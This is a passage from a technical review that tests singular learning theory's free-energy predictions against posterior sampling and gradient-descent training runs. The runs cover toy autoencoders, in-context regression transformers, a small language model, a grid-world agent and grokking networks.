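Sorting samples by their number of corners can misclassify them, because a sample may have five corners without being close to the pentagon solution. Chen and colleagues checked the sorting by mapping the samples so that similar ones appear close together, using a distance that ignores rotations and relabelling. They also inspected individual samples from the clusters at several dataset sizes n. Above about n = 400, the samples were close to known critical points, and the largest cluster on the maps again changed from pentagons to hexagons between n = 600 and n = 700.

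Repeat experiments with fewer features matched the theory's predictions. With four features, the square reconstructs every input perfectly and no triangle does, so the square should hold most of the posterior at every n, and it did. With five, the theory predicts that the posterior shifts from squares to pentagons, and the samples showed this shift. A square with one positive bias never held the largest share of the posterior, as predicted, even though its loss is lower than the ordinary square's.

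The five-feature experiment is a weaker test of timing because the paper lists four possible values of λ for the ordinary square, from 4 to 5.5. With the constants from the prior, these values put the crossing anywhere from about 190 to about 380.

### How much the agreement shows

Ten datasets can't locate the crossing very precisely. Calculated from the losses of the two solutions at each feature strength, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across data points. At n = 600, the hexagon's total advantage in fit therefore averages 12.3, with a standard deviation of about 4 across datasets. A change of 1 in that advantage moves the crossing by about 55 data points, so the crossing in a single dataset could easily come 200 data points early or late. Averaging over ten datasets reduces the typical error to roughly 75 data points, so a match to within 100 is about as good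 as the experiment could have produced.

This variation may also explain why the change looked less sharp than the formula suggests. At n = 1,000, the formula predicts about two pentagons in 3,000 samples. In the run that Chen and colleagues inspected at that n, hexagons were by far the most common, but pentagons still formed their own cluster and there were a few 5⁺-gons.

The constants are a larger worry. Taking them from the prior alone leaves out how steeply the loss rises in the constrained directions and how far the parameters can move in the free ones. The pentagon's value is also just a lower bound. Its sixth bias can be any sufficiently negative number, and a more negative one makes the parameter vector longer. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the same theory to Bayesian inference over programs, warns that constant terms can compete with the terms in n and log n.

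With the tabulated losses and λ values, a crossing between 600 and 700, as in the samples, requires Δc to be between about 2.7 and 4.6. The value from the prior is just inside that range. If there were no difference in λ, Δc would have to be between about 12 and 14. So the result supports the combined prediction and gives some support to the complexity term, but it doesn't measure Δλ separately from the constants.

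The factor of two arises because the paper writes the likelihood as a Gaussian with a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error, but the losses in its table are the full squared error. If the sampler used the likelihood as written, ΔL should be half as large, which moves the crossing from 601 to about 1,317. The formula would then still favour pentagons by about 17 to 1 at n = 1,000, although hexagons dominated the samples there.

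It is unclear which version the sampler used. The simplest explanation is that it used the full squared error, in which case the comparison with 601 is sound. If it used the factor of 1/2, the omitted constants must be large enough to make the crossing happen more than 600 data points earlier, and the match with 601 is a coincidence. In both cases the posterior moved from the simpler solution to the more complex one as n grew, but it is uncertain whether the formula predicted when this would happen.

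The test also covers a narrow range of n. Below about 400, the posterior spreads out, more samples lie far from any known solution, and variants of the square with higher loss begin to appear. At large n, where the formula should be most accurate, the sampler fails. At n = 4,000, most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one moved to the hexagon, so the proportions depended mostly on where the chains had started.

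### Replications and extensions

In *Toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis write that they reproduced the 2023 results before studying data in which several features can be active at once. The results they describe come from training runs and so don't provide a second measurement of the posterior. Lakkapragada (2025) also used training runs of the toy model in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*.

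Neubauer and Assis also report a hexagon that the 2023 paper didn't classify, with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1, and call it the true global minimum. Their features are either fully on or fully off, and this hexagon perfectly reconstructs a single feature that is fully on. When feature strengths are spread between 0 and 1, as in the 2023 experiment, its loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). That is higher than the loss of either the pentagon or the ordinary hexagon, so the calculation above didn't need to include it.

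*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) looks for sharp changes in the posteriors of other small models, namely mixture models, regression with low-rank matrices, and neural networks with redundant hidden units. It varies β, the power to which the likelihood is raised, instead of the sample size. As β increases, the posterior concentrates where the model effectively uses fewer degrees of freedom, and near the change it fluctuates between competing configurations. Raising β gives more weight to differences in loss, much as adding data does. But here the posterior moves toward simpler configurations, while in the autoencoder it moved toward a more complex one. The experiments therefore add examples of abrupt change but don't test the tradeoff between fit and complexity that gave the figure of 601.

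The evidence for modular addition is indirect. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a 2023 hackathon project, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob used Langevin sampling to estimate λ around trained networks. Such estimates can show that two solutions differ in complexity, which is one of the things needed to predict a crossing. Observing the crossing would require sampling the whole posterior at a series of sample sizes, which can be hard even with 18 parameters, as the sampler's failure at n = 4,000 shows.

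Recent papers still rely on the 2023 experiment. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites it as verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the link to stages of SGD training a conjecture. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* takes the idea of competing internal models from the same experiment, but treats the neighbourhood of each point on a training run as a separate Bayesian model. This makes larger networks easier to study, but a sampler confined to one neighbourhood can't show posterior mass moving to a distant one.

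## What does gradient descent do in the same toy model?

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature autoencoder by SGD. The runs paused at the same kinds of polygon that appear in the posterior, and each time a run moved from one polygon to another, its loss fell and its estimated λ rose. But they never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest shift in the posterior.

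### How the polygons get their names

In the catalogue's polygons, each feature is in one of three states. It can have a working arrow, and the network reconstructs it. It can have a constant output of 1/12 as a guess, like the sixth feature of the 5⁺-gon. Or it can be off, with an output that is always zero, like the sixth feature of the pentagon.

In a name such as 4⁺⁺⁻, the number counts the corners, each plus stands for a feature with a constant guess, and each minus stands for a corner that is off. Any other feature is also off, and the name leaves it out. So 4⁺⁺⁻ is a square with three working corners, one corner that is off and two constant guesses. The 4⁺-gon has four working corners, one constant guess and one feature that is off.

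The loss of any square can be calculated from its name. A working corner adds nothing, because four arrows at right angles don't interfere. Each feature the model guesses as a constant adds 0.0486, and each feature that is off adds 0.0556. The 4⁺⁺⁻-gon has two constant guesses and one feature that is off, so its loss is 0.153.

### The training runs

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 data points and trained for 4,500 passes through them (225,000 steps), with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Each run started at a square, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to every parameter. They chose this start so that the runs would pass through high-loss critical points early, which makes transitions easier to see.

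Even so, only about a quarter of 30 random seeds produced a transition. Chen and colleagues show eight such runs individually, including their main example. That run went from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ and then to the pentagon, with a flat stretch in the loss at each stage and a sudden drop between stages.

The second experiment had 400 runs, each starting from a random sample of the posterior at n = 100. The training set again had 1,000 points, and training lasted 5,000 passes. For most of training, the loss curves were on plateaus at the levels of the catalogued critical points. Chen and colleagues plot the curves together but do not report how many runs finished at each level.

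Chen and colleagues call a move a dynamical transition if a run is near one critical point and later near another, without meeting a third in between. In this model, one can look for these transitions by drawing the six arrows at any step and seeing which polygon they form. A sudden drop in the loss isn't enough evidence, since a loss curve can be S-shaped for other reasons.

They list eight different transitions, shown below. The losses are exact. The λ values are exact for the pentagon and the 5⁺-gon, but estimated for the squares. The last column gives the sample size at which the two solutions have equal free energy, calculated from these values and the constants that Chen and colleagues take from the prior.

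| Transition | Loss | λ | Equal free energy at n of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7 | 237 |
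| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,600 |

In each of the first six transitions, the square's label loses one plus and one minus. A feature that had a constant guess gains an arrow and replaces a corner that was off. Each transition lowers the loss by 0.0486, the amount that one constant guess adds to it.

The loss formula shows why this move lowers the loss. A constant guess of 1/12 is wrong whenever some other feature is active, because the correct output is then zero. If the guessing feature grows a short arrow pointing away from a working corner, its output for that corner's inputs moves closer to zero. In a complete square, its output for the opposite corner's inputs gets worse by the same amount. If the opposite corner is off and its arrow has shrunk, that output gets worse by less, so the total loss falls.

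### Estimates of λ along a run

Chen and colleagues estimated λ every 30 passes, using Langevin sampling around the current parameters. The estimate jumped up at each transition while the loss dropped, so the two curves look like staircases going in opposite directions.

The estimates of λ were negative at the most degenerate squares, although a true λ can't be negative. The sampler had reached parameters with lower loss than its starting point, and sometimes it had moved to a better polygon. Chen and colleagues kept the same sampler settings throughout a run because they couldn't know in advance which critical points the run would visit.

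For the values in the table, they estimated λ again at each known critical point, with steps 20 to 2,000 times smaller. They ran ten chains per point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the point itself. The estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, compared with exact values of 7 and 8.5. The estimate for the 5⁺-gon was further off, at 9.9 compared with an exact value of 8.5. The squares are still in a sensible order, with lower estimates for those that have more corners off.

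Squares with both a plus and a minus in their names also pose a problem for the free-energy formula, which needs the lowest-loss point of a phase to lie inside the phase. The downhill move described above leads to points of lower loss arbitrarily close to such a square, so the sampler's escapes are not caused just by bad settings. Discarding the chains that escape produces a usable number, but it is less clear how that number relates to posterior mass.

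### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

From these runs, Chen and colleagues proposed that dynamical transitions in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents. If a training run moves from A to B, then B should overtake A in the posterior ranking at some sample size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes the dynamical transition as the "shadow" of the Bayesian one.

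The hypothesis doesn't predict when the move happens during training. It also doesn't include the converse, that every Bayesian transition shows up in training. Chen and colleagues write that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation, and that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

The argument for the hypothesis starts from the fact that a dynamical transition lowers the loss. If B has a lower loss than A and the constants are equal, the crossing equation has a solution only if B also has a higher λ, so one only has to check that λ rose. Murfet, who co-wrote the 2023 work, said in a forum reply that this is the only real obstruction at large enough n. He expects a rise in λ to be hard to prove outside toy networks, but one can estimate λ at both points and compare.

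When the constants differ, Chen and colleagues plot the two free-energy curves and look for a crossing. They conclude that all eight transitions probably have antecedents, with two possible exceptions, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, for which they call the analysis inconclusive. The estimated rises in λ for these two are 0.2 and 0.07, but the estimates have standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0. The crossings also occur at 23 and 14 data points, which are too few for an asymptotic formula to be reliable.

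The second of these depends entirely on the prior. Without the prior's constant, the 4⁻⁻-gon has lower free energy than the 4⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon at every sample size, so there is no swap. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* makes the general point that a different prior can delay a Bayesian transition or remove it. This is awkward for the hypothesis because these SGD runs don't use a prior. The same training run could have a Bayesian antecedent under one prior and not under another, so anyone testing the hypothesis has to decide which prior to use.

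Most of the other six are also less secure than the verdict suggests. All but one of their crossings fall below n = 400, where the posterior samples are hard to interpret. For 4⁺ → 5, the paper's calculation uses λ = 5 for the square and puts the crossing at n = 380, but using the estimate of λ = 5.8 moves it to n = 237. The remaining crossing, from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, occurs at a value of n where the hexagon should already hold nearly all the posterior mass. The antecedents in the six-feature model are therefore calculated, not observed. The nearest thing to an observation is in the five-feature model, where the sampled posterior shifted from squares to pentagons.

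### What could have refuted it

A transition that lowered both the loss and λ, without raising the constant, would contradict the hypothesis, because the ranking could never swap. If only λ fell and the constant rose, the ranking might still swap, but that would depend on the prior.

In this model, such a refutation was very unlikely. The 18 catalogued critical points form 153 pairs, and in 151 of them the point with the lower loss has the higher estimated λ. A process that jumped at random from one catalogued point to any other with lower loss would therefore pass the test about 99% of the time. The matching staircases reflect this relationship between loss and estimated λ across the catalogue, and they are little evidence of how SGD chooses among the critical points.

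If the transitions in a run occur in the same order as the crossings in n, and the constants are equal, the hypothesis also predicts that each successive transition lowers the loss by less per unit of added λ. All the observed sequences fit this prediction, but in 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 the two values are 0.0292 and 0.0286, and the uncertainty in λ is far larger than the gap between them. In two of the other sequences, both transitions lower the loss by 0.0486, so the prediction only requires λ to rise more in the second transition than in the first. It did in both sequences, by a wider margin.

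This is a somewhat better test than the first, because a run could have visited its plateaus in an order that broke the rule. But only three sequences have more than one transition, and the estimates for the squares are noisy.

### The missing move from pentagon to hexagon

Chen and colleagues report not observing the shift from pentagon to hexagon as a dynamical transition, but add that it may occur with a low probability per step. This doesn't refute the antecedent hypothesis, under which a transition in training implies one in the posterior, but not necessarily the reverse. It does count against the stronger idea that training takes a network to whichever solution has the lowest free energy for its dataset.

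The training sets had 1,000 points. At that size, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon. But of the eight runs that Chen and colleagues show individually, four ended at the pentagon and stayed there, and the other four ended at squares, which have even higher free energy at that size. This mismatch doesn't depend on the formula or on the unresolved factor of two, because hexagons also dominated the posterior samples at n = 1,000.

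At n = 1,000, every chain of the posterior sampler visited other phases as well as the hexagon within its 5,500 steps. An SGD run lasted 225,000 steps. The two kinds of step aren't comparable in size or in the computation they require, but the sampler could move between polygons in a reasonable time, and SGD apparently couldn't make this particular move.

A likely reason is that the pentagon's missing feature is off. If its arrow is short and its bias is well below zero, the gradient for its two arrow coordinates and its bias is exactly zero on every data point, and therefore on every batch. Random batches then add no noise to SGD's updates of these three parameters, so the feature stays where it is however long training lasts. A posterior sampler can move all 18 parameters whether or not the loss depends on them, so it can move along the flat directions until the feature switches on again.

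The same reasoning accounts for where the other runs stopped. In the first seven transitions in the table, the number of features that are off never changes. A constant guess turns into a working arrow each time, and the features that were off remain off. One can count them in the eight individual runs:

| Features off at the first plateau | Runs | Where they ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | pentagon |
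| 2 | 2 | square |
| 3 | 1 | 4⁻ |
| 4 | 1 | 4⁻⁻ |

In all eight runs, which is a small number, gradient descent turned every constant guess into a working arrow and then stopped. Predicting the endpoint required knowing how many features were off at the first plateau. The free-energy ranking was the same for all eight runs, apart from chance differences between datasets if the datasets differed, and it would have predicted a hexagon each time.

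The count also suggests that the starting points matter. A hexagon needs all six features working, and none of the eight runs had all six available at its first plateau. No run that settled at a pentagon was seen to move to the hexagon, even though the posterior gives the hexagon much more weight. But a run from a different start might form a hexagon directly, so this doesn't show that SGD never finds one.

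The last transition in the table, from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, is the only one where a feature stops being off. It doesn't occur in any of the eight individual runs, so it presumably comes from the 400 runs that started at posterior samples. It can happen if the missing feature's bias is only slightly negative, so that the feature still responds to some inputs and receives a gradient. Its bias can then rise to 1/12.

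This transition also goes against the free-energy ranking at the actual sample size, n = 1,000. The pentagon still has lower free energy than the 5⁺-gon there, with posterior odds of about 30 to 1 in its favour, but the run moved to the 5⁺-gon, which has lower loss. This still counts as a success under the hypothesis's definition, because the two free energies cross at some n. But anyone who used the ranking at n = 1,000 to predict the next move from the pentagon would have chosen the hexagon and ruled out the 5⁺-gon.

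The hexagon is still hard to reach from the 5⁺-gon. Chen and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss at the 5⁺-gon and found it positive in every direction except the one that rotates all the arrows together. The 5⁺-gon is therefore a local minimum, and the loss has to rise before the sixth arrow can grow. This is because the five working arrows, unlike those in an incomplete square, point evenly in all directions. Pointing a short sixth arrow away from any of them doesn't lower the loss on average, and the arrow starts to interfere with its neighbours.

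Chen and colleagues say the same critical points appear in both settings because the shape of the loss determines both where the posterior concentrates and where SGD slows down. But the transitions between those points can differ, because where an SGD run goes next depends on which downhill routes are open from its current parameters, and there are none from a pentagon whose sixth feature is firmly off.

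## Does the trade-off between loss and complexity predict the order of learning in transformers and agents?

The trade-off predicts the general direction of learning fairly well but the details poorly. Small transformers and a simple game-playing agent mostly move from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with lower loss. But the estimated λ falls in some stages of training, and some networks stay permanently at a simple solution even though the posterior should eventually concentrate elsewhere.

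### Ridge regression against memorisation

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear regression. Each training sequence has a hidden task, a list t of eight numbers. The sequence contains 16 examples, each with an input x of eight random numbers and a label y equal to t·x plus noise of variance 0.125. The network predicts each label from its input and the earlier examples, so it has to infer the task from those examples.

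The tasks come from a fixed pool of M tasks, drawn once from a normal distribution. Two strategies do well:

- Ridge regression ignores the pool. It fits a task to the examples by least squares, with a penalty on large values, and it works equally well on new tasks.
- The memorising predictor averages the M tasks in the pool, giving each the weight exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. It has the lowest possible loss on the pool but does badly on other tasks.

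The strategies differ most early in a sequence. Four examples give ridge regression no information about half of the eight dimensions, while a predictor that has memorised a few hundred tasks can usually identify the current one. As M grows, the pool becomes more like the full normal distribution and the gap in loss shrinks. The λ of the memorising solution should also rise, because the network has more to store.

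Putting these trends into the log-odds formula gives a different prediction for each range of M:

| Pool size M | Memorising solution compared with ridge | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower λ | Straight to memorising |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher λ | Toward ridge first, then to memorising |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher λ | To ridge, and still there when training ends |

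In the intermediate range, the network should also take longer to leave ridge as M grows.

### What the transformers did

The main network had 2.65 million parameters. Carroll and colleagues trained one copy for each of 23 values of M, from 1 to 32,768, and another with an unlimited supply of tasks. All the copies started from the same parameters and trained for 150,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of SGD. Each batch held 1,024 new sequences, so the amount of data seen grew with the number of steps. The analogy with Bayesian learning is most natural in this setting.

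At the end of training, the networks with M up to 128 behaved like the memorising predictor, and those with M of 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. The networks with M of 182 and 256 were somewhere between the two, and their loss was still falling slowly.

For M from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks fell toward the level of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge. The loss was lowest at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 9,200 for M = 64 and step 14,700 for M = 128, so larger pools did delay the move away from ridge regression.

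Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions on a common set of 512 sequences throughout training, using principal component analysis to find the main ways the predictions varied. One of the two leading directions matched the difference between ridge and memorising. The intermediate networks moved toward ridge along this direction, then turned away. Principal component analysis can produce similar turns from random drift, so Carroll and colleagues trust the result only because the turns coincide with the low points in the loss on new tasks. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

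Next they estimated λ for the trained networks. Among the networks that had memorised their pool, λ rose with M, as the explanation requires, and passed the value for ridge at about the pool size where the detour first appeared. Above M = 32, however, the estimates stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the networks may only partly implement the memorising predictor. If λ really is flat from M = 32 to M = 128, only the shrinking gap in loss is left to explain why networks with larger pools left ridge later.

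The estimates have other weaknesses. The sampler had not fully converged for the smallest pools. It used nβ = 30, the value Watanabe's temperature would give for about 150 data points, but the networks were trained on 153.6 million sequences. No network with M of 362 or more ended up memorising, so λ for the memorising solution could not be estimated at those values of M, and the "much higher λ" in the last row of the table is an assumption.

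Estimates of λ during training give partial support. For the smaller intermediate pools, λ jumped at about the time the network began to leave ridge. For the larger ones, the jump was weaker or missing. λ also fell late in training in every network, which may have hidden the jump.

### The threshold that Bayesian selection does not predict

The memorising predictor has a lower loss than ridge for every finite M, so given enough data, the posterior should always move to it if the network can represent it. But above the task-diversity threshold, between M = 128 and M = 362, the transformers reached ridge and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this failure and consider four explanations without choosing one.

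The network may be too small to implement the memorising predictor well enough to beat ridge. Smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, which is consistent with this explanation. But storing 362 tasks takes only about 2,900 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters, so storage alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. It may be harder to compare all the tasks with the examples using only two layers.

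Training may also have been too short, though the timing of the low point in the loss on new tasks is evidence against this. We would expect that low point to approach the end of training as M neared the threshold, but for M = 362 it came at step 28,300 of 150,000.

Third, the network may lose its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the late fall in λ, and in a similar transformer many internal weights shrink to zero during such a fall. Finally, gradient descent may follow a different rule from Bayesian selection.

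By a rough calculation, the result is far from the Bayesian prediction. At a minimum of the loss, λ is at most half the number of parameters, or about 1.3 million here. After 153.6 million sequences, the complexity penalty λ log n is therefore at most about 25 million. The Bayesian posterior could still favour ridge only if memorising improved the log probability by less than 0.16 per sequence on average. With 362 tasks, memorising improves it by more than 10 on the sixth example alone, because by then the memorising predictor has almost always identified the task, while ridge still has no information about three of the eight dimensions.

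So if the network can represent the memorising predictor, and each sequence counts as one data point, the posterior would have moved to that predictor long before training ended. Constants could prevent this only if they exceeded a billion. Too little training could still be the explanation, but only if each training sequence counts for much less than one data point in the formula.

### Stages in a small language model

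Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used λ to divide training into stages. They estimated λ at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and put a boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes inside the network that coincided with the stages.

They studied two transformers. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters, which learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned the regression task above with unlimited tasks. The last column of the table shows the fall in loss divided by the rise in λ.

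| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the network learned | Loss reduction per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which | 0.088 |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens | 0.054 |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Attending to the previous token | – |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Continuing patterns seen earlier in the text | 0.046 |
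| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified | 0.19 |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicting zero for every input | 0.015 |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Using the examples | 0.015 |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Specialising to inputs of typical size | – |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further specialising | – |
| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.6 | Nothing identified | 0.008 |

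In stages 3 and 4, the language model develops a single mechanism called an induction circuit. Some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) first learn to attend to the previous token. Other heads then use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

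The method finds changes in the network without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. In the regression model, Hessian-based measures showed less clear boundaries. Later work applied the same idea to parts of a network, which Hoogland and colleagues say gives a more detailed picture of the network's development.

The biggest changes come in the early stages, where loss falls and λ rises, as the trade-off predicts. The order of the stages is a stricter test, because if they were Bayesian transitions with equal constants, each should reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The language model's last stage breaks this rule by a wide margin. Taken at face value, the figures imply a posterior that moves directly from the network at the end of stage 1 to the final network, without concentrating on any network in between.

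This is weak evidence against the theory because the rise in λ in that stage is small and hard to measure. Also, λ is defined at a local minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one. But the same uncertainty limits how strongly the early stages support the theory.

### An agent looking for cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average return and that of the current policy (the rule for choosing actions). The posterior weights each policy by exp(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of recorded attempts at the task. The paper proves a version of Watanabe's formula for this posterior under certain conditions. The best policies meet these conditions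 if, for example, actions have fixed outcomes and the network can represent an optimal policy.

The experiment uses a mouse in an 11 × 11 grid of cells. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every extra step it takes. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random cell otherwise. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, few enough to calculate regret exactly.

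Training typically passed through three phases:

- In phase 1, the mouse ignores the cheese and moves up or left at random.
- In phase 2b, it still heads for the top-left corner but passes through the cheese if it lies on a shortest route there.
- In phase 3, it takes a shortest path to the cheese wherever it is.

Phase 2a is a version of phase 2b that ignores the cheese. The paper measures the distance between the network's policy and each of these patterns, and counts the network as in a phase when the distance to that phase's pattern is below 15% of its maximum.

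With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the estimates of λ averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2b and 329 in phase 3 across 25 runs. Regret dropped sharply at each transition while λ rose. The length of the weight vector increased steadily through training, without steps, so λ did not just reflect the size of the weights.

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, runs went directly from phase 1 to phase 3, as did some runs with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. The trade-off correctly predicts the direction of this effect. Raising α or γ makes the improvement from phase 1 to phase 2b smaller relative to that from phase 2b to phase 3, which narrows the range over which phase 2b ranks first.

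The formula does less well on the order of the phases in the main setting. For idealised versions of the three policies, and ignoring attempts that run out of time, regret is about 0.51 in phase 1, 0.37 in phase 2b and zero in phase 3. Combining these values with the average λ estimates, and assuming equal constants, gives the following crossings:

| Swap in ranking | Fall in regret | Rise in λ | Equal free energy at n of about |
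|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 overtakes phase 2b | 0.37 | 203 | 4,600 |
| Phase 3 overtakes phase 1 | 0.51 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Phase 2b overtakes phase 1 | 0.14 | 98 | 6,100 |

Phase 2b therefore never ranks first, so the posterior should go straight from phase 1 to phase 3. But 23 of the 25 runs passed through phase 2b.

The paper's own figures support the same conclusion. It compares the two transitions in those 23 runs to show that λ isn't just a linear function of regret, and finds that λ rose more per unit of improvement in the first than in the second. For the posterior to pause at phase 2b, λ has to rise more per unit of improvement in the second. The mismatch isn't decisive, because the posterior would pause there if the true λ of phase 2b were below about 110 instead of 126, and the estimates could easily be off by that much. Unequal constants could also produce the pause. But the "opposing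 staircases" of falling regret and rising λ, which the paper presents as confirmation, do not establish that free energy explains the sequence.

The middle phase matters to people who build such agents because a run that stops there produces a mouse that goes to the corner when its designer wanted it to go to the cheese. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the two policies earn the same return. The paper also estimated λ using only attempts with the cheese in the corner. This estimate often spiked when the network switched from phase 2b to phase 3, but it varied much more within and between runs.

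### Transitions that lower λ

The loss of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model fell by 0.12 and its λ fell by 56 between the end of its second stage and the end of its fourth. If the two solutions had equal constants, the posterior should never have favoured the earlier one. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in the third stage of the language model. Unless the constants differ, these transitions are evidence against Chen and colleagues' antecedent hypothesis.

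These stages may not be transitions between critical points. In the regression model, they last for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, during which many weights in the normalisation layers shrink to zero. The output then depends on fewer parameters, which Hoogland and colleagues think explains part of the fall in λ. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. Estimated λ also drifted down during the mouse's third phase in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The network seems to have found a simpler way to represent the same policy.

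Grokking is the best-known case. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trained a two-layer network, whose hidden units square their inputs, on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, training accuracy reached its ceiling almost at once. λ rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on unseen sums climbed. The λ estimates used only training data but still showed a change that training accuracy did not.

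The paper also derives formulas for λ, but they do not show that the generalising solution is simpler. For a solution that uses all K hidden units in a generic way, λ is K(3p − 1)/2, where p is the modulus. For memorisation it is at most pK/2, about a third as much. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorisation formula holds the first layer fixed and so ignores complexity in those weights. The generalising solution may also use fewer distinct units, which would lower its λ. The evidence for the fall in λ therefore comes from the sampled estimates.

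As with the regression model, the simple trade-off would rank the later solution first at every dataset size. Grokking can have a Bayesian counterpart only if the lower-order terms favour memorising, for instance if the prior puts more weight near that solution. The posterior would then put more weight on memorising when the training set is small enough, which is testable. None of these studies measured the constants.

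Lower-order terms could not explain the delay within a run on a fixed dataset either. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses λ only to determine which solution the posterior prefers, and attributes the timing to training dynamics. The outcome also varies between runs. Only 168 of Lakkapragada's 500 networks grokked on the same kind of task.

### Which transitions did anyone forecast?

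None of these studies measured the loss and λ of two solutions, used them to calculate when one should replace the other, and then tested that prediction against a training run.

The reinforcement-learning paper comes closest to a forecast. Before describing its experiments, it predicts that regret will fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that λ will rise at each drop. The prediction about λ is more informative, because researchers had already seen many agents learn in stages. However, it covers only the direction of change, not which policies will appear or when. The main setting was also chosen because it produced two transitions most often.

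The paper includes an equation that gives the time of the move from phase 1 to phase 2b to within about 9%. It comes from fitting a line to the observed times, with α and 1/(1 − γ) as inputs, and uses neither free energy nor λ.

Carroll and colleagues explained a pattern that others had already found. Raventós and colleagues had reported the task-diversity threshold in 2023, and Panwar and colleagues had noticed the detour through ridge in 2024. Carroll and colleagues newly tested whether λ rises with M and crosses the value for ridge in the right place, and it did, apart from the plateau. Hoogland and colleagues describe stages after the fact. They draw the boundaries from the λ curve, so λ is expected to change from stage to stage. Their main finding is that changes inside the network line up with those boundaries.

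These studies don't show a Bayesian transition in the larger models either, because their samplers stayed close to a single trained network and could not detect posterior mass shifting to another solution.

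## Is there a mechanism that draws noisy gradient descent toward degenerate solutions?

Among parameters that fit equally well, the posterior concentrates around the most degenerate ones because they have the most volume near them. SGD doesn't compute this volume, so some other mechanism would have to draw it there. A commenter on the forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* accepts the result about the posterior but sees no such mechanism. The commenter can see why SGD would end up in broad basins, but not why it would move toward the special points where several basins meet.

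Another commenter gives the example of a model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x that must learn to output zero. Its loss is θ₁²θ₂², so the best parameters form the same cross as in the earlier a²b² example, and the posterior favours the centre. Every point on the cross gives the same function, but a run that stops slightly short of the cross has a smaller error near the centre. If both parameters are 0.1 too large, the output is 0.01x near (0, 0) and 0.11x near (0, 1).

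Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, describes a mechanism that would draw gradient descent toward degenerate solutions if the noise is equally strong in every direction. The noise in ordinary SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, which changes the result considerably.

### How noise across a valley causes drift along it

Larsson studies a continuous-time version of Langevin sampling that starts at zero loss and has a very small learning rate η. If one unit of time is 1/η² steps, the parameters x follow

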